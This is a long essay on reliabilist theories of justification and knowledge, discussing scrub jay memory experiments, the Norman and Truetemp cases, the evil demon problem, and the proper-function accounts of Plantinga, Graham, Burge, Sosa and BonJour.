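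A sceptic will object that we can't tell whether our own ways of forming beliefs are reliable. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, answers that many sceptics claim nobody could have justified beliefs about the outside world even if the world were just as it seems, and that reliabilism shows how people could. If our senses are in fact reliable, the beliefs we form from them are justified, whether or not we can prove that our senses are reliable. This is a good answer to someone who says that knowledge is impossible, but it gives no evidence that human faculties are reliable.

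### Kornblith and animal knowledge

Goldman set out to explain what people ordinarily mean by "justified". In *Knowledge and its Place in Nature*, Kornblith (2002) argues that philosophers should study knowledge itself rather than our concept of it, much as chemists study gold rather than the meaning of "gold". He thinks knowledge is a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not anyone has a word for it. His evidence is that cognitive ethologists, who study animal minds in natural settings, regularly explain what they observe by saying that animals know things. On his account, this knowledge is reliably produced true belief.

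In a passage reproduced by QuoteForever, Kornblith says that belief is enough to explain what an individual animal does, but that we need to talk about knowledge to explain "the cognitive capacities of a species". Piping plovers, for example, nest on the ground and lure intruders away by pretending to have a broken wing. A plover that believes a fox is close to its nest will put on this display whether or not it knows that the fox is there. But to explain why plovers in general can keep track of intruders, we have to mention that the ability gives them true beliefs regularly enough to protect their eggs.

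This seems right about many abilities, but it may show only that we need to talk about reliability, with "knowledge" as a convenient name for what reliable processes produce. Success also doesn't always depend on reliability in Goldman's sense. The imaginary frog with the crude detector does well even though three out of four of its "fly" signals are false, because it misses few flies. Kornblith bases his case for reliability on studies of what particular animals can do, not on survival alone, because he agrees with Stich, as he told 3:AM, that there is no quick argument from our evolutionary origins to the reliability of our minds.

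### What do scrub jays keep track of?

Scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested whether the birds remember what they hid, where they hid it and how long ago. Jays prefer wax worms (moth larvae) to peanuts, but the worms rot. *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, points out that these jays were hand-raised, so the experimenters could control whether a bird ever learned that the worms rot.

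Each bird hid worms in one side of a sand-filled tray and peanuts in the other, in separate sessions 120 hours apart. Four hours after the second session, it could search both sides. Worms hidden in the second session were still fresh by then, while worms hidden in the first were 124 hours old and rotten. In the final tests, the experimenters removed all the food and put in new sand, so the birds could not find anything by sight or smell.

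| Birds' earlier experience | First look when worms were 4 hours old | First look when worms were 124 hours old |
|---|---|---|
| Old worms were rotten | 80% on the worm side | All on the peanut side |
| Worms were always fresh | All on the worm side | All on the worm side |
| Old worms were missing, as if stolen | All on the worm side | 71% on the worm side |

If jays simply forgot worms faster than peanuts, the birds that had only ever found fresh worms should also have switched sides after the long delay, but they did not. *Episodic memory in animals?* explains why the delay matters. A rat can learn by simple association to press the left lever for water and the right one for food, so remembering what is where does not require memory of a particular event. The jays' choice also depended on when they had hidden the food.

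However, only five birds in the group that had found rotten worms completed the tests. *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) reports a version, completed by only four birds, with a long delay of 76 hours and two extra trays where the birds had hidden nothing. After four hours, all four went first to the worm tray, compared with the one in four expected by chance. After 76 hours, only one went first to the tray with the nuts. Over the whole search, the birds looked more often for worms after the short delay and for nuts after the long one, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was significant for direct pokes of the beak, which the researchers think are better aimed than sideways swipes. The new results point in the same direction as the old ones but add little evidence, especially about the long delay.

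Even the original result does not show that jays have beliefs. A bird could combine the kind, place and age of its food in something like a map without having any thought it could deny or reason from. *Why might animals remember?* describes another finding that looks more like belief. When jays find that one kind of food has decayed faster or slower than expected, they change their predictions about other hidden food of that kind. But Worsfold and colleagues point out that no test of behaviour can show whether a jay experiences anything like remembering.

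The experiment recorded where the birds looked, not how often their memories were correct, so it did not measure reliability either. The trays were empty in the final tests, so if a jay believed there were fresh worms under the sand, it was wrong. That belief was therefore not knowledge, though on Goldman's theory it might still have been justified, since the same kind of memory may usually lead jays to food.

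### Norman and Truetemp

Reliability is how often a kind of process yields true beliefs over many uses. An outsider with good enough records could work out how reliable a jay's process is without asking how anything seems to the jay. Justification is a status that a particular believer has in holding a particular belief. Reliabilists claim that reliability gives the believer this status, so critics look for cases of reliability without justification, or the reverse.

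In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a man whose clairvoyance is completely reliable but who has no evidence for or against having it. Norman has a hunch that the president is in New York, and believes it. BonJour argued that the belief is irrational. If Norman thinks he is clairvoyant, he does so without any reason. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, so he should dismiss the hunch.

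Keith Lehrer's 1990 example is about a man called Truetemp. During an operation, a surgeon secretly puts a device in his head that measures the temperature and makes him think of it. Truetemp finds himself believing that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside. He is right, and the device is always accurate, but he has no idea why he believes this and never checks.

Goldman replied in 1986, in a passage Beddor quotes, that Norman does have evidence against his hunch. If Norman were clairvoyant, he would probably have noticed by now, because he would have had strange beliefs that turned out to be true. He could have reasoned this way and given up the belief, so he is in much the same position as Jones. Truetemp likewise has every reason to think that he can't feel the temperature to within half a degree.

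To test this reply, Beddor imagines Norman as a baby who sees his mother, hears the dog and senses by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. Norman has not lived long enough to notice that he lacks evidence of a special power. Beddor is inclined to think that all three beliefs are justified, though he admits that others may find the clairvoyant one less justified. If Beddor is right, reliability alone can justify the beliefs of a creature with no evidence about its own faculties, such as a baby, a frog or a jay, but an adult who has such evidence must also take it into account.

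Jack Lyons instead blames the odd origins of Norman's and Truetemp's beliefs. He thinks a belief that doesn't come from reasoning is justified only if the system that produced it developed through some mixture of inborn constraints and learning. He describes an alien called Nyrmoon, whose species evolved reliable clairvoyance and uses it as we use sight. Nyrmoon's hunches do seem justified. But Beddor imagines a cousin of Nyrmoon's who was born without clairvoyance and got an even better version of it from radioactive waste an hour after birth. He thinks her hunches are just as justified. One reason may be that she grew up among clairvoyants and so, unlike Norman, has no evidence against her power. Evolution would then matter more for the evidence it leaves a creature with than for its own sake.

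### A new account of defeaters

Goldman's reply relies on his second condition, which has its own problems. Suppose Dina sees a sculpture that looks red. Steph, who works at the museum, tells her that it is white and lit by hidden red lights. Then Cora, the curator, says that Steph is thinking of a different sculpture. Dina now seems justified again in believing that it is red. But believing Steph is still a reliable process available to Dina, since Steph is usually right. If Dina used it, she would give up her belief, so Goldman's condition implies that she is not justified.

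Beddor revises the theory to fix this. A person has a reason to believe something if they are in a state that one of their reliable processes would turn into that belief. The way the sculpture looks is one such reason. A defeater is a reason to think that the belief is false, or that the original reason is a poor guide to the truth. To work out which reasons are undefeated, Beddor uses a procedure that the philosopher John Pollock devised. Every reason counts at the first stage. At each later stage, a reason counts only if none of its defeaters counted at the stage before.

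| Dina's reason | Start | Stage 1 | Stage 2 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sculpture looks red | counts | doesn't count | counts |
| Steph says the light is red | counts | doesn't count | doesn't count |
| Cora says Steph is mistaken | counts | counts | counts |

Dina's belief is justified because the reason behind it counts from stage 2 onwards. Norman's hunch is not justified. His clairvoyant state gives him a reason to believe that the president is in New York, but his life so far gives him a defeater, and he has nothing to counter it. The theory now makes justification depend on everything the believer has to go on, as BonJour wanted, but it still uses reliability to explain what counts as a reason.

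Beddor also extends reliabilism to degrees of confidence. Confidence is not true or false, but it can be closer to or further from the truth. One common way to measure the error is to square the distance between a person's confidence and the truth, which is 1 if the thing is so and 0 if not. Suppose that one rustle in ten comes from a predator. An animal that is always certain there is a predator has an average error of 0.9. An animal that is always 10% confident has an average error of

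(0.1 × 0.9²) + (0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.09

Both animals may run from every rustle, but on this version of the theory the cautious one has a much better claim to be justified.

### The new evil demon

In Beddor's example, Renée seems to live an ordinary life, but a demon causes all her experiences. When she seems to pick up a cup of coffee, there is no cup. Her perception is almost always wrong, yet she seems as justified as anyone else in believing what she sees. If she is, reliability isn't necessary for justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* traces this problem to work by Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer in 1983.

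Some reliabilists reply that Renée is blameless but not justified. Similarly, a driver whose speedometer has just broken may be blameless for doing 61 miles an hour in a 60 zone, but he is still speeding. Beddor finds this reply unsatisfying because it is hard to say what Renée should believe instead. It would be odd for her to deny that she is holding a cup, or even to have no opinion.

Another reply is to judge Renée's perception by its reliability in our world, not hers. Goldman suggested this in 1979 for the opposite case, in which a kind demon makes people's wishes come true. Wishful thinking would then be reliable, but most people would hesitate to call it justified. If we judge by our own world, Renée's perceptual beliefs are justified and the wishful thinkers' beliefs are not, which seems correct in both cases. But Renée's demon could judge by *his* world and conclude, just as correctly,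 that our beliefs are unjustified. In 1986 Goldman proposed judging by "normal" worlds, meaning those that fit our general beliefs about what the world is like. Critics asked why those beliefs should set the standard if they might be unjustified themselves. Others define normal conditions in terms of perception's function.

If Hoffman's interface theory were true, the problem would be less remote, because humans would be roughly in Renée's position about shapes and perhaps about space. But the example does not count against reliabilism about *knowledge*. Renée's beliefs are false, so everyone agrees that she doesn't know she is holding a cup. A reliabilist could concede that she is justified and still hold that perception gives knowledge only if it is reliable.

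### Which process produced the frog's percept?

The process that forms a belief belongs to many types. When Smith looks out of her window and sees a maple, the process is perception, but it is also vision, vision in good light, and vision on a Tuesday. These types may differ in reliability, so a reliabilist has to say which one matters. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, who pressed this objection in 1998, doubted that anyone could choose one without being arbitrary.

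The imaginary frog shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose it correctly signals "fly" and that this signal counts as a belief. The table uses the frog's earlier record over 1,000 moments and adds new figures for near objects in good light, which are consistent with that record.

| Type of process | Times used | Times correct | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector, firing or silent | 1,000 | 720 | 72% |
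| The detector firing | 360 | 90 | 25% |
| The detector firing at something near, in good light | 70 | 63 | 90% |
| The detector firing at this fly, at this moment | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The same percept could therefore be justified or unjustified, although nothing about the frog or the fly has changed. The narrowest type is clearly wrong, since it would make every true belief perfectly reliable and every false one perfectly unreliable. Choosing among the others is harder.

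One proposal is to classify a way of forming beliefs by whatever type people would ordinarily name. Olsson's *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* develops a version of this, drawing on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's finding that people agree closely about how to label things. For example, most people shown a Labrador say "dog", not "Labrador" or "animal". Martin Jönsson tested whether people also agree about how to label ways of forming beliefs, by showing them clips from television crime dramas and asking how a character had come to believe something. For 12 of the 16 clips, more than half of the participants used the same verb. Judgments of how reliable the character's method was also closely matched other participants' judgments of how justified the belief was. These results are encouraging for beliefs like those in the clips, but people have few words for the processes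 inside a frog.

Lyons instead uses cognitive science to identify the relevant type. He proposes that it is the procedure the brain actually carries out, together with any psychological factors that affect how it runs, such as attention or the size of the image on the retina. For the frog, distance and light would be relevant if they change how its eye and brain process the image, but the day of the week would not. It still seems unclear whether to count the times the detector stays silent. If we do, the frog's many correct silences help to justify its "fly" signals, even though most of those signals are false. I think a reliabilist should assess the two outputs separately, but facts about the frog's brain don't settle that.

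Beddor, following Juan Comesaña, argues that rival theories have the same problem. Suppose Poirot has excellent evidence that the groundskeeper is guilty, but believes it only because a ouija board told him so. His belief is not justified, and any theory that explains why must say what he based it on. But we can describe that basis as broadly or as narrowly as we can describe a process. This is a fair point against critics who think they can avoid the problem by appealing to evidence, but it does not tell anyone which description to choose.

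### What does reliability add to a true belief?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology*, Plato wanted to understand how knowledge, unlike true opinion, is good for the person who has it. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates observes that a traveller with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get there as surely as one who knows the way. Reliabilists have particular difficulty explaining why knowledge is better than true opinion. Many of them think that truth is the only thing worth having for its own sake in a belief, and that reliability is valuable because it leads to truth. But if a belief is already true, it is hard to see what a reliable source could add to its value. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski makes the comparison that a good cup of espresso tastes no better because a reliable machine made it.

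Goldman and Olsson replied in 2009 that someone who knows something is more likely to have true beliefs in the future than someone who guessed correctly, because the knower will probably use the same reliable process again. Suppose two jays each choose the one tray out of four that has worms. The first remembers where the worms are and is right 90% of the time, while the second guesses and is right 25% of the time. They eat equally well today, but over the next ten searches the first should be right about nine times and the second two or three times.

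This explains why we should want to be like the first jay, but its advantage comes from its memory rather than from today's belief. If both birds died tonight, the first would have gained nothing from knowing where the worms were instead of just being right about them. Selection works in much the same way, since a lucky find feeds a bird as well as a remembered one, and a good memory helps only over many searches.

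## What might justification need beyond reliability?

Norman's clairvoyance is never wrong, and it leads him to believe that the president is in New York, though he has no idea why he believes it. People are much readier to credit a jay with knowledge, even though its memory may be right only nine times in ten. Norman must therefore lack something other than reliability. Some philosophers think he lacks a faculty that works as it is supposed to. Others think his success does not come from a skill of his own, or that he has no reason for his belief. The choice between these explanations affects whether animals know anything, and whether a creature needs an evolutionary past to have knowledge.

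### Plantinga's conditions for warrant

Boyce and Plantinga, in *Proper Functionalism*, describe a man called Sam whose brain lesion gives him a variety of beliefs. Most are wildly false, but one, that he has a brain lesion, is true. Sam has no evidence for it and attributes his unusual opinions to his originality. Every lesion of this kind makes its victim believe that he has one, so the belief is true whenever a lesion produces it. But it seems clear that Sam does not know he has a lesion.

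A reliabilist could reply that the relevant process is everything the lesion does to Sam's beliefs, which is far from reliable. Boyce and Plantinga try to block this reply by supposing that the lesion sets off several separate processes, only one of which produces the true belief. Whether they are entitled to suppose this depends on how we should classify processes, which reliabilists have not settled. Boyce and Plantinga's own explanation is that Sam's belief is true by accident, because his brain is not working as it should.

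Plantinga uses the word "warrant" for whatever turns true belief into knowledge. In the Gifford Lectures' *Warrant*, the opening chapter of a book from 1993, he proposes as a first approximation that a belief has warrant if:

1. the faculties that produce it are functioning properly,
2. they are in an environment like the one for which they were designed,
3. the part of the design plan that governs them aims at true belief, and
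4. that part of the plan is a good one, so that beliefs formed according to it in such an environment are very likely to be true.

Plantinga adds that the more firmly the person holds such a belief, the more warrant it has. A design plan specifies how a thing works when it works properly, like a carmaker's figures for how fast an engine should run after a cold start. He allows in this chapter that the plan could come from God, from evolution or from both. Working properly is not the same as working in the usual way. If a disaster blinded nearly everyone, the few people who could still see would not have defective eyes.

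To show why the environment matters, Plantinga imagines a person who wakes up on a distant planet. Invisible elephants there give off radiation that makes humans believe a trumpet is sounding nearby. An elephant wanders past and, by coincidence, someone is playing a trumpet in a soundproof booth. The person's belief is true and their brain is working properly, but they do not know that a trumpet is sounding.

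The requirement that the plan aim at truth excludes beliefs that have some other purpose. A patient with a serious illness may be more confident of recovery than the evidence allows, because optimism improves her chances. Her brain may be working as it should, but she does not know that she will recover, even if she later does recover. In another patient, the illness might remove this optimism, so that he concludes he will probably die. Plantinga thinks this belief can have warrant even though part of the man's mind has failed, because the parts that aim at truth are working.

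A mind's design must not only aim at true beliefs but also be likely to produce them. An incompetent angel might design creatures to have true beliefs, yet leave them with beliefs that are nearly all false. The creatures would function exactly as the angel intended, in the environment it intended, but any true belief they had would be true by luck.

A belief can meet all four conditions and still be true by luck. Boyce and Plantinga's example is a man who says he owns a Chevrolet van. Unknown to him, his van has just been towed away and destroyed, but he has also just won another one in a contest. Plantinga later added a condition to exclude this kind of luck.

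### Can evolution aim at truth?

For an evolved brain, the hardest condition to meet is that its design plan must aim at true belief. Plantinga came to think that only a conscious designer, not natural selection, can give something a function. Wunder (2008), in *Anti-naturalism and proper function*, replies that an atheist can explain natural functions in terms of health, and objects that Plantinga's argument sets too strict a standard for a successful definition.

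Even if selection gives hearts the function of pumping blood, Burge thinks it cannot give perception the function of being accurate, because biological functions are practical and accuracy is not. "Evolution does not care about veridicality," he writes, in a passage that Peter Graham (2014) quotes in *The Function of Perception*. Accuracy is a relation between a percept and what it represents, and does not by itself keep an animal alive. An accurate glimpse of a fox does not help a rabbit that stays where it is.

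Graham replies that almost nothing an organ does would count as a biological function if a function had to be good for the animal in itself. A polar bear's fur matches the snow, which isn't good for the bear in itself but explains how it gets close to its prey, and so how it eats. Similarly, an animal's accurate perception of where a predator is can explain how it gets away. An effect needs only to play a part in such an explanation to be a biological function.

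Burge also imagines an animal like a rabbit whose predator detector mostly gives false alarms. Each alarm makes the animal run, and the exercise keeps it fit enough to escape when a predator does come. Burge counts a false alarm as an error of representation but not as a biological failure. Graham answers that the detector can have two functions, just as a tongue serves for both eating and talking. A false alarm serves the function of exercising the animal but fails at the function of detecting danger. If the detector regularly put predators in the wrong place, even a fit animal might run straight into one.

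Graham's reply shows that accuracy can be a biological function, but not that it is one for any particular faculty. Whether it is depends on whether accuracy helps explain why the faculty exists. The case that it does is strong for the vision that guides an animal's reaching and running, and much weaker for the patient's optimism.

A faculty, like the rabbit's detector, can also have the function of producing true beliefs but rarely do so, just as sperm rarely fertilise an egg. Graham therefore requires that selection, or some similar process, favoured the faculty for producing true beliefs *reliably*. Animals whose hearts pumped steadily did better than those whose hearts pumped now and then, so steady pumping is part of the heart's function. Likewise, if animals with reliably accurate eyesight did better than those whose eyesight was only occasionally accurate, reliable accuracy is part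 of the eyes' function.

### Entitlement and a good history

Entitlement is a positive standing that a believer need not be able to state or defend. Graham, in *Warrant, functions, history*, thinks that a chimpanzee can have it, although the animal presumably cannot think about evidence or functions. The chimpanzee does not have to follow a rule, any more than a heart follows a rule when it beats as it should. On Graham's theory, a belief has this standing if it comes from a normally functioning process whose function is to form true beliefs reliably. Functioning normally means working in the way that produced true beliefs when the process acquired its function.

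Graham argues that if someone secretly put a person's brain in a vat and fed it false signals, the person would still be entitled to believe what they seemed to see. Their visual system would still work normally, although it no longer produced true beliefs. He compares it to a heart that a surgeon removes during an operation and keeps beating in a dish, which works perfectly although it pumps no blood. This is his answer to the problem of Renée, whom a demon deceives about everything around her.

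In 2004, Michael Bergmann first proposed dropping the environment from Plantinga's conditions to give an account of justification. *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions* (Graham 2023) arranges this and other accounts as grades of warrant. The second, third and fourth grades each keep the earlier requirements and add one more. The fifth replaces the requirement added by the fourth with a stricter one.

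| Grade | What it requires | Similar accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The process works normally, is reliable in normal conditions and has the function of reliably forming true beliefs | Bergmann's justification, Graham's entitlement |
| 2 | The process is in normal conditions now | Plantinga's four conditions |
| 3 | The belief is true because the process worked normally in those conditions | Millikan's and Sosa's accounts of knowledge |
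| 4 | The process would not easily have led to a false belief in this situation | Plantinga's later account |
| 5 | A belief that the process forms in this way could not possibly be false | A demand that some recent philosophers make of knowledge |

The fourth grade deals with cases like that of a driver who looks at a real barn in an area where, unknown to him, nearly all the other apparent barns are painted fronts. His eyes work normally and he is right because he sees a barn, but he could easily have been wrong.

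A strict reliabilist will ask why the first grade should matter. If the brain in the vat is nearly always wrong, it seems irrelevant that it *would* be right somewhere else. Graham answers that the process exists, and works as it does, because working that way has reliably produced true beliefs, so its link to truth is not merely hypothetical. I think this explains why the deceived person has done better than someone who guesses. But it does not make the belief any more likely to be true, so a reliabilist who cares only about that has no reason to accept Graham's answer.

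### Millikan and the red berries

According to Graham, Millikan's 1984 paper "Naturalist Reflections on Knowledge" proposed that a known belief is true because a process whose function is to form true beliefs worked normally in normal conditions. He reads her as treating this condition as necessary for knowledge and probably as nearly sufficient. A known belief must therefore come to be true in the way that explains why the process exists.

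The islanders are born believing that red berries are poisonous. Those who stayed at home are right for the same reason their ancestors were, which is that poisonous red berries grow there. If selection favoured their aversion because it produced true beliefs, Millikan's theory implies that they know the berries are poisonous, even though none of them could give a reason for believing it.

The migrants, who found different plants in the same colours on another island, are harder to judge. If normal conditions include the plants that grew at home, the migrants are outside normal conditions and are right only by luck. If normal conditions require only that red berries be poisonous, the new island meets them too, and the migrants know. The history of selection fits both descriptions, just as it fits several descriptions of what the frog's signal means. Choosing the first because the migrants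 seem merely lucky would be unsatisfying, since the theory should explain that judgment rather than rely on it.

### Burge on perception

Burge also thinks that perceptual beliefs can have good standing without reasons, but he does not base this on selection. In *Entitlement*, he divides "warrant", a good standing that even a false belief can have, into justification, which comes from a reason, and entitlement, which does not. A toddler who sees a ball roll past knows that it is moving. She cannot yet think about her own perceptions, so she cannot reason that it looks to her as if the ball is moving and that her eyes are usually right. An adult could reason like this, but Burge thinks the reasoning would not strengthen the original belief.

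On his view, the standard that a percept must meet comes from what a percept is. He argues for this roughly as follows:

1. Any inaccurate percept fails in some way, simply as a percept.
2. It need not fail in any practical way, since an inaccurate percept can be useful and an accurate one harmful.
3. All biological functions are practical.
4. So percepts have a function, being accurate, that is not a biological one.

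Burge calls this a representational function, and he says belief has one too, which is to be true. The argument seems to show that accuracy is not the same as usefulness. But Graham can accept this and still hold that accuracy is also a biological function in many animals, because it helps explain how they survive.

The standard does not guarantee that anyone meets it. Burge holds that a perceptual belief has entitlement only if it comes from a well-functioning, reliable ability whose connection with its subject matter is no accident. Evolution still matters indirectly, because on his view percepts get their content from regular relations between perceivers and their surroundings, and many of these relations date back to the perceivers' ancestors. A person can be entitled to a false belief if their senses are working well but the situation misleads them.

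Suppose a gene had spread only because it protected its bearers from disease, and reliable colour vision was a side effect. On Graham's theory, the first creatures with this vision would not be entitled to their beliefs about colour until learning or use had given it the right function. On Burge's theory, they could be entitled as soon as they had percepts of colour and reliable ways of forming beliefs from them. Burge's answer seems more natural, since it is hard to see why the creatures should have to wait. Graham could reply that until accuracy starts to help them, nothing distinguishes their reliable vision from a lucky accident like Sam's.

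### Sosa's archer

The American philosopher Ernest Sosa looks to the believer's skill for what justification needs beyond reliability. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), he compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, and adroit if it shows the archer's skill. But a shot can be both and still hit the target by luck. A gust of wind might blow a skilful shot off course, and a second gust might blow it back. Sosa calls a shot apt only if it is accurate *because* it is adroit.

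A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it comes from a reliable ability of the believer, and apt if it is true because of that ability. Someone who reads the correct time off a stopped clock uses a real skill, but that skill is not why their belief is true, so the belief is not apt.

Sosa calls apt belief animal knowledge, although people have it too. Reflective knowledge also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt. The driver in the district of painted barns is right because he can recognise a barn by sight, so Sosa grants him animal knowledge. But he wrongly assumes that the conditions are good for recognising barns, so he does not have reflective knowledge. Many people would say that the driver does not know at all, and the distinction makes Sosa's verdict easier to accept.

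Graham points out a close parallel between abilities and functions. Adroitness corresponds to normal functioning, and aptness to fulfilling a function by working normally. The important difference is that an ability, unlike a function, need not have a history. An archer is skilful because of what she would do if she shot in reasonable conditions, and this seems to be true of her now, however she came to be that way.

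It can be hard to say whose skill explains a success. Jennifer Lackey imagines a visitor who arrives in Chicago and asks the first adult he meets for directions to a famous tower. The passer-by knows the city well and tells him the way. The visitor now seems to know it too, but he is right mainly because of the passer-by's knowledge. Sosa can answer that a success may depend on several people's abilities, as a goal may depend on a whole team. But if a small contribution from the visitor is enough, requiring skill rules out fewer cases than it first seemed to.

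### BonJour's demand for a reason

BonJour thinks that Norman lacks something more basic. Suppose that F is whatever feature makes a belief worth holding, such as being the product of clairvoyance. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), BonJour holds that an argument of this form must be available:

1. This belief has feature F.
2. Beliefs with feature F are very likely to be true.
3. So this belief is very likely to be true.

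A reliabilist is satisfied if both premises are true. BonJour also requires the believer to have good reasons to accept them, and Norman has none. He thinks it is irresponsible to keep believing something without any reason to think it true. Sellars, who placed knowledge in the "space of reasons", had made a similar demand.

The demand is hard to satisfy even in ordinary cases. The reasons for the second premise must be good, so the believer seems to need reasons for those reasons, and so on. BonJour answered at the time that beliefs can support one another as parts of a coherent system, without resting on a final reason. But few people, and no small children, have surveyed their beliefs to check that they are coherent.

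Burge objects that responsibility matters only where a person has some control. A child who sees a red ball does not decide to believe that it is red. BonJour could reply that adults can often stop and reconsider a belief, as Norman could. This is plausible, but it makes reflection a duty only for creatures that can reflect. It would not follow that other creatures have no justified beliefs.

### Kornblith on checking one's beliefs

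Kornblith, who defends animal knowledge, questions whether reflection deserves its special status. In *On Reflection* (2012), he argues that if a belief needs to be checked by reflection because perception might be unreliable, then reflection needs checking for the same reason. Reflection is another process that produces beliefs, in this case about one's own beliefs and reasons, and it improves matters only if it is reliable.

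Suppose a person forms 1,000 beliefs, 900 of them true, then reviews them all and discards those that seem poorly supported.

| How the person reviews beliefs | True beliefs kept | False beliefs kept | Share true afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches most errors | 855 | 40 | 96% |
| Approves nearly everything | 855 | 95 | 90% |
| Doubts true beliefs more than false ones | 720 | 95 | 88% |

The second reviewer can give a reason for every remaining belief but is no more reliable than before, and the third is worse off after reflecting.

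Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about their own reasons. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the experimenters asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when they suggested that it might have made a difference, nearly everyone denied it. A shopper who looked inward for a reason would have found one that had not led to the choice.

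People do catch mistakes by checking a sum or asking themselves where they heard a rumour, so experiments like this do not show that reflection is usually useless. Kornblith argues that we have to find out when reflection works rather than assume that it does. Sosa's account already allows for this, because the second belief in reflective knowledge must itself be apt, and a belief that comes from an unreliable review cannot be.

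BonJour could answer that he is asking what it is reasonable to believe from the believer's own point of view, and that he never recommended reflection as a way to get more true beliefs. Norman's hunch looks just as groundless to Norman however reliable his hunches have been. But Beddor's theory of defeaters also implies, on reliabilist grounds, that Norman's belief is unjustified. So we can agree with BonJour about Norman without requiring a reason for every belief.

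### Five cases

The table applies four of these accounts to particular believers. Suppose the frog has the crude detector whose "fly" signals are wrong three times out of four, but this time a fly is there. The jay's worms are where it remembers hiding them, and the president is in New York. The deceived duplicate has the same inner life as a normal person but sees a cup that does not exist. Swampman, the chance copy of Davidson, appeared a minute ago and is looking at a red ball.

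| Believer | Graham: entitled? | Burge: entitled? | Sosa: animal knowledge? | BonJour: justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | Probably not | No | Probably not | No |
| Scrub jay | Yes, if it has beliefs | Yes, if it has beliefs | Yes, if it has beliefs | No |
| Norman | Probably not | Probably not | Disputed | No |
| Deceived duplicate | Depends on its past | Depends on its past | No | Yes |
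| Swampman | Not yet | Not yet | Yes, if he has beliefs | Yes, if he has beliefs |

Burge denies the frog entitlement because he thinks only propositional states, such as beliefs, can have it. The frog's perception of the fly is not such a state, even if it is accurate. On Graham's theory the frog also lacks entitlement, but because its detector does not reliably produce true signals. If the signal meant only "small dark moving thing", however, it might be right nearly every time, and the frog's only shortcoming would be its lack of beliefs. Sosa's theory is harder to apply. A baseball batter who gets a hit three times in ten is very skilful, so success in one case out of four need not rule out skill at catching flies. But an ability that usually produces false beliefs hardly seems to be a skill at knowing.

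The jay meets the requirements of every account except BonJour's, provided that its memory of the worms is a belief and not just something like a map. Graham's account also requires that selection or learning favoured this memory because it was reliably right, which is plausible, since a jay that misremembers goes hungry. A follower of BonJour could say that the jay has something valuable that resembles knowledge. But they would still have to answer Kornblith's question of what reflection, which can itself go wrong, would add for the jay.

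Whether Norman's belief is justified depends largely on where his clairvoyance came from. If it appeared by chance, it has no function, so Graham would deny him entitlement. Graham treats Lehrer's Truetemp the same way, because a device that a surgeon secretly installed has no function *for Truetemp*. If Norman's clairvoyance had guided him successfully for years, it could have acquired a function, but then he would probably have noticed it. Burge likewise says that a truth-finding machine is not part of a person's ability if a scientist connected them to it without their knowledge. He also holds that a belief is defective if the believer ignores evidence against it, as Norman does. On Sosa's theory, Norman could have animal knowledge if clairvoyance is a stable ability of his, but he lacks reflective knowledge because he has no grounds for thinking that the hunch is apt.

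Whether the duplicate is entitled to believe in the cup depends on how it came to be deceived. If it is a normal human being whose brain someone put in a vat last night, its visual system still has its old function and works normally, so Graham grants it the first grade of warrant, and he reports that Burge also thinks warrant persists in such cases. It does not meet Plantinga's conditions for warrant, because the vat is not the environment its faculties were designed for. But if the duplicate is a brain that came together by chance in empty space, Graham thinks it has no mind. The belief is false in either case, so Sosa does not call it knowledge, though it can still be adroit. For BonJour, the duplicate is as justified as the normal person because it has the same reasons.

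These philosophers disagree most sharply about Swampman. Sosa thinks Swampman could have warranted beliefs soon after he appears, if not at once, which would show that warrant requires neither God nor evolution. Boyce and Plantinga question whether such a being is possible, and suggest that if it is, it might have acquired a design plan by accident. If he has no design plan, they say, there is no way he is *supposed* to form beliefs, so even his reliable ones are true by luck.

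Graham accepts that Swampman will come to have warranted beliefs because, like Shea, he thinks functions can also come from learning and from helping to keep an organism alive. He adds that Swampman is much worse off than Davidson at the first instant. Swampman seems to remember a life he never had, and has never done the reasoning or read the books behind most of his opinions. Even his belief about the ball does not yet come from seeing it, because no light from the ball has reached his eyes.

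This is convincing about the instant Swampman appears, but less convincing about the minute that follows. Suppose he sees a car coming and steps back. His brain has processed the light from the car exactly as Davidson's would have. On Graham's theory, his vision may not yet have the function of producing true beliefs, because it has not yet helped him survive. It could begin to acquire that function by saving him from the car. His next belief about traffic might then be warranted although this one was not, which seems odd if he forms both in the same way. Graham replies that our intuitions about this short interval are, or should be, "wobbly", and that most philosophers of mind deny that Swampman starts out with any definite thoughts. If they are right, he has no belief about the car to assess. But Graham's defence then depends on a theory of content, which Sosa can reject by holding that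 Swampman thinks as soon as he appears.

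## Does believing in unguided evolution undermine trust in our own minds?

A person can have a reliable faculty and still lose the right to rely on it. In Goldman's example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but he should have stopped trusting them once his parents told him, falsely, that he had amnesia that year. Plantinga argues that people who believe in evolution without God are in a similar position with all their faculties, because their beliefs about the origin of their minds give them a reason to distrust those minds.

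By naturalism, Plantinga means the view that there is no such person as God or anything like God. He does not attack evolution, which he thinks God could have guided. He attacks the combination of the two, roughly as follows:

1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that human faculties are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate.
2. Anyone who accepts naturalism and evolution and sees this has a defeater for the belief that their own faculties are reliable.
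3. Anyone with a defeater for that belief has one for every belief their faculties produce, including their belief in naturalism and evolution.
4. No argument can remove the defeater, because they would have to use the same faculties to follow it.
5. So nobody who sees all this can rationally accept both naturalism and evolution.

Even if Plantinga's argument succeeds, naturalism could still be true, because his conclusion is about what a person can rationally believe. It does not apply to someone who has never considered how probable it is that our minds are reliable if naturalism and evolution are both true.

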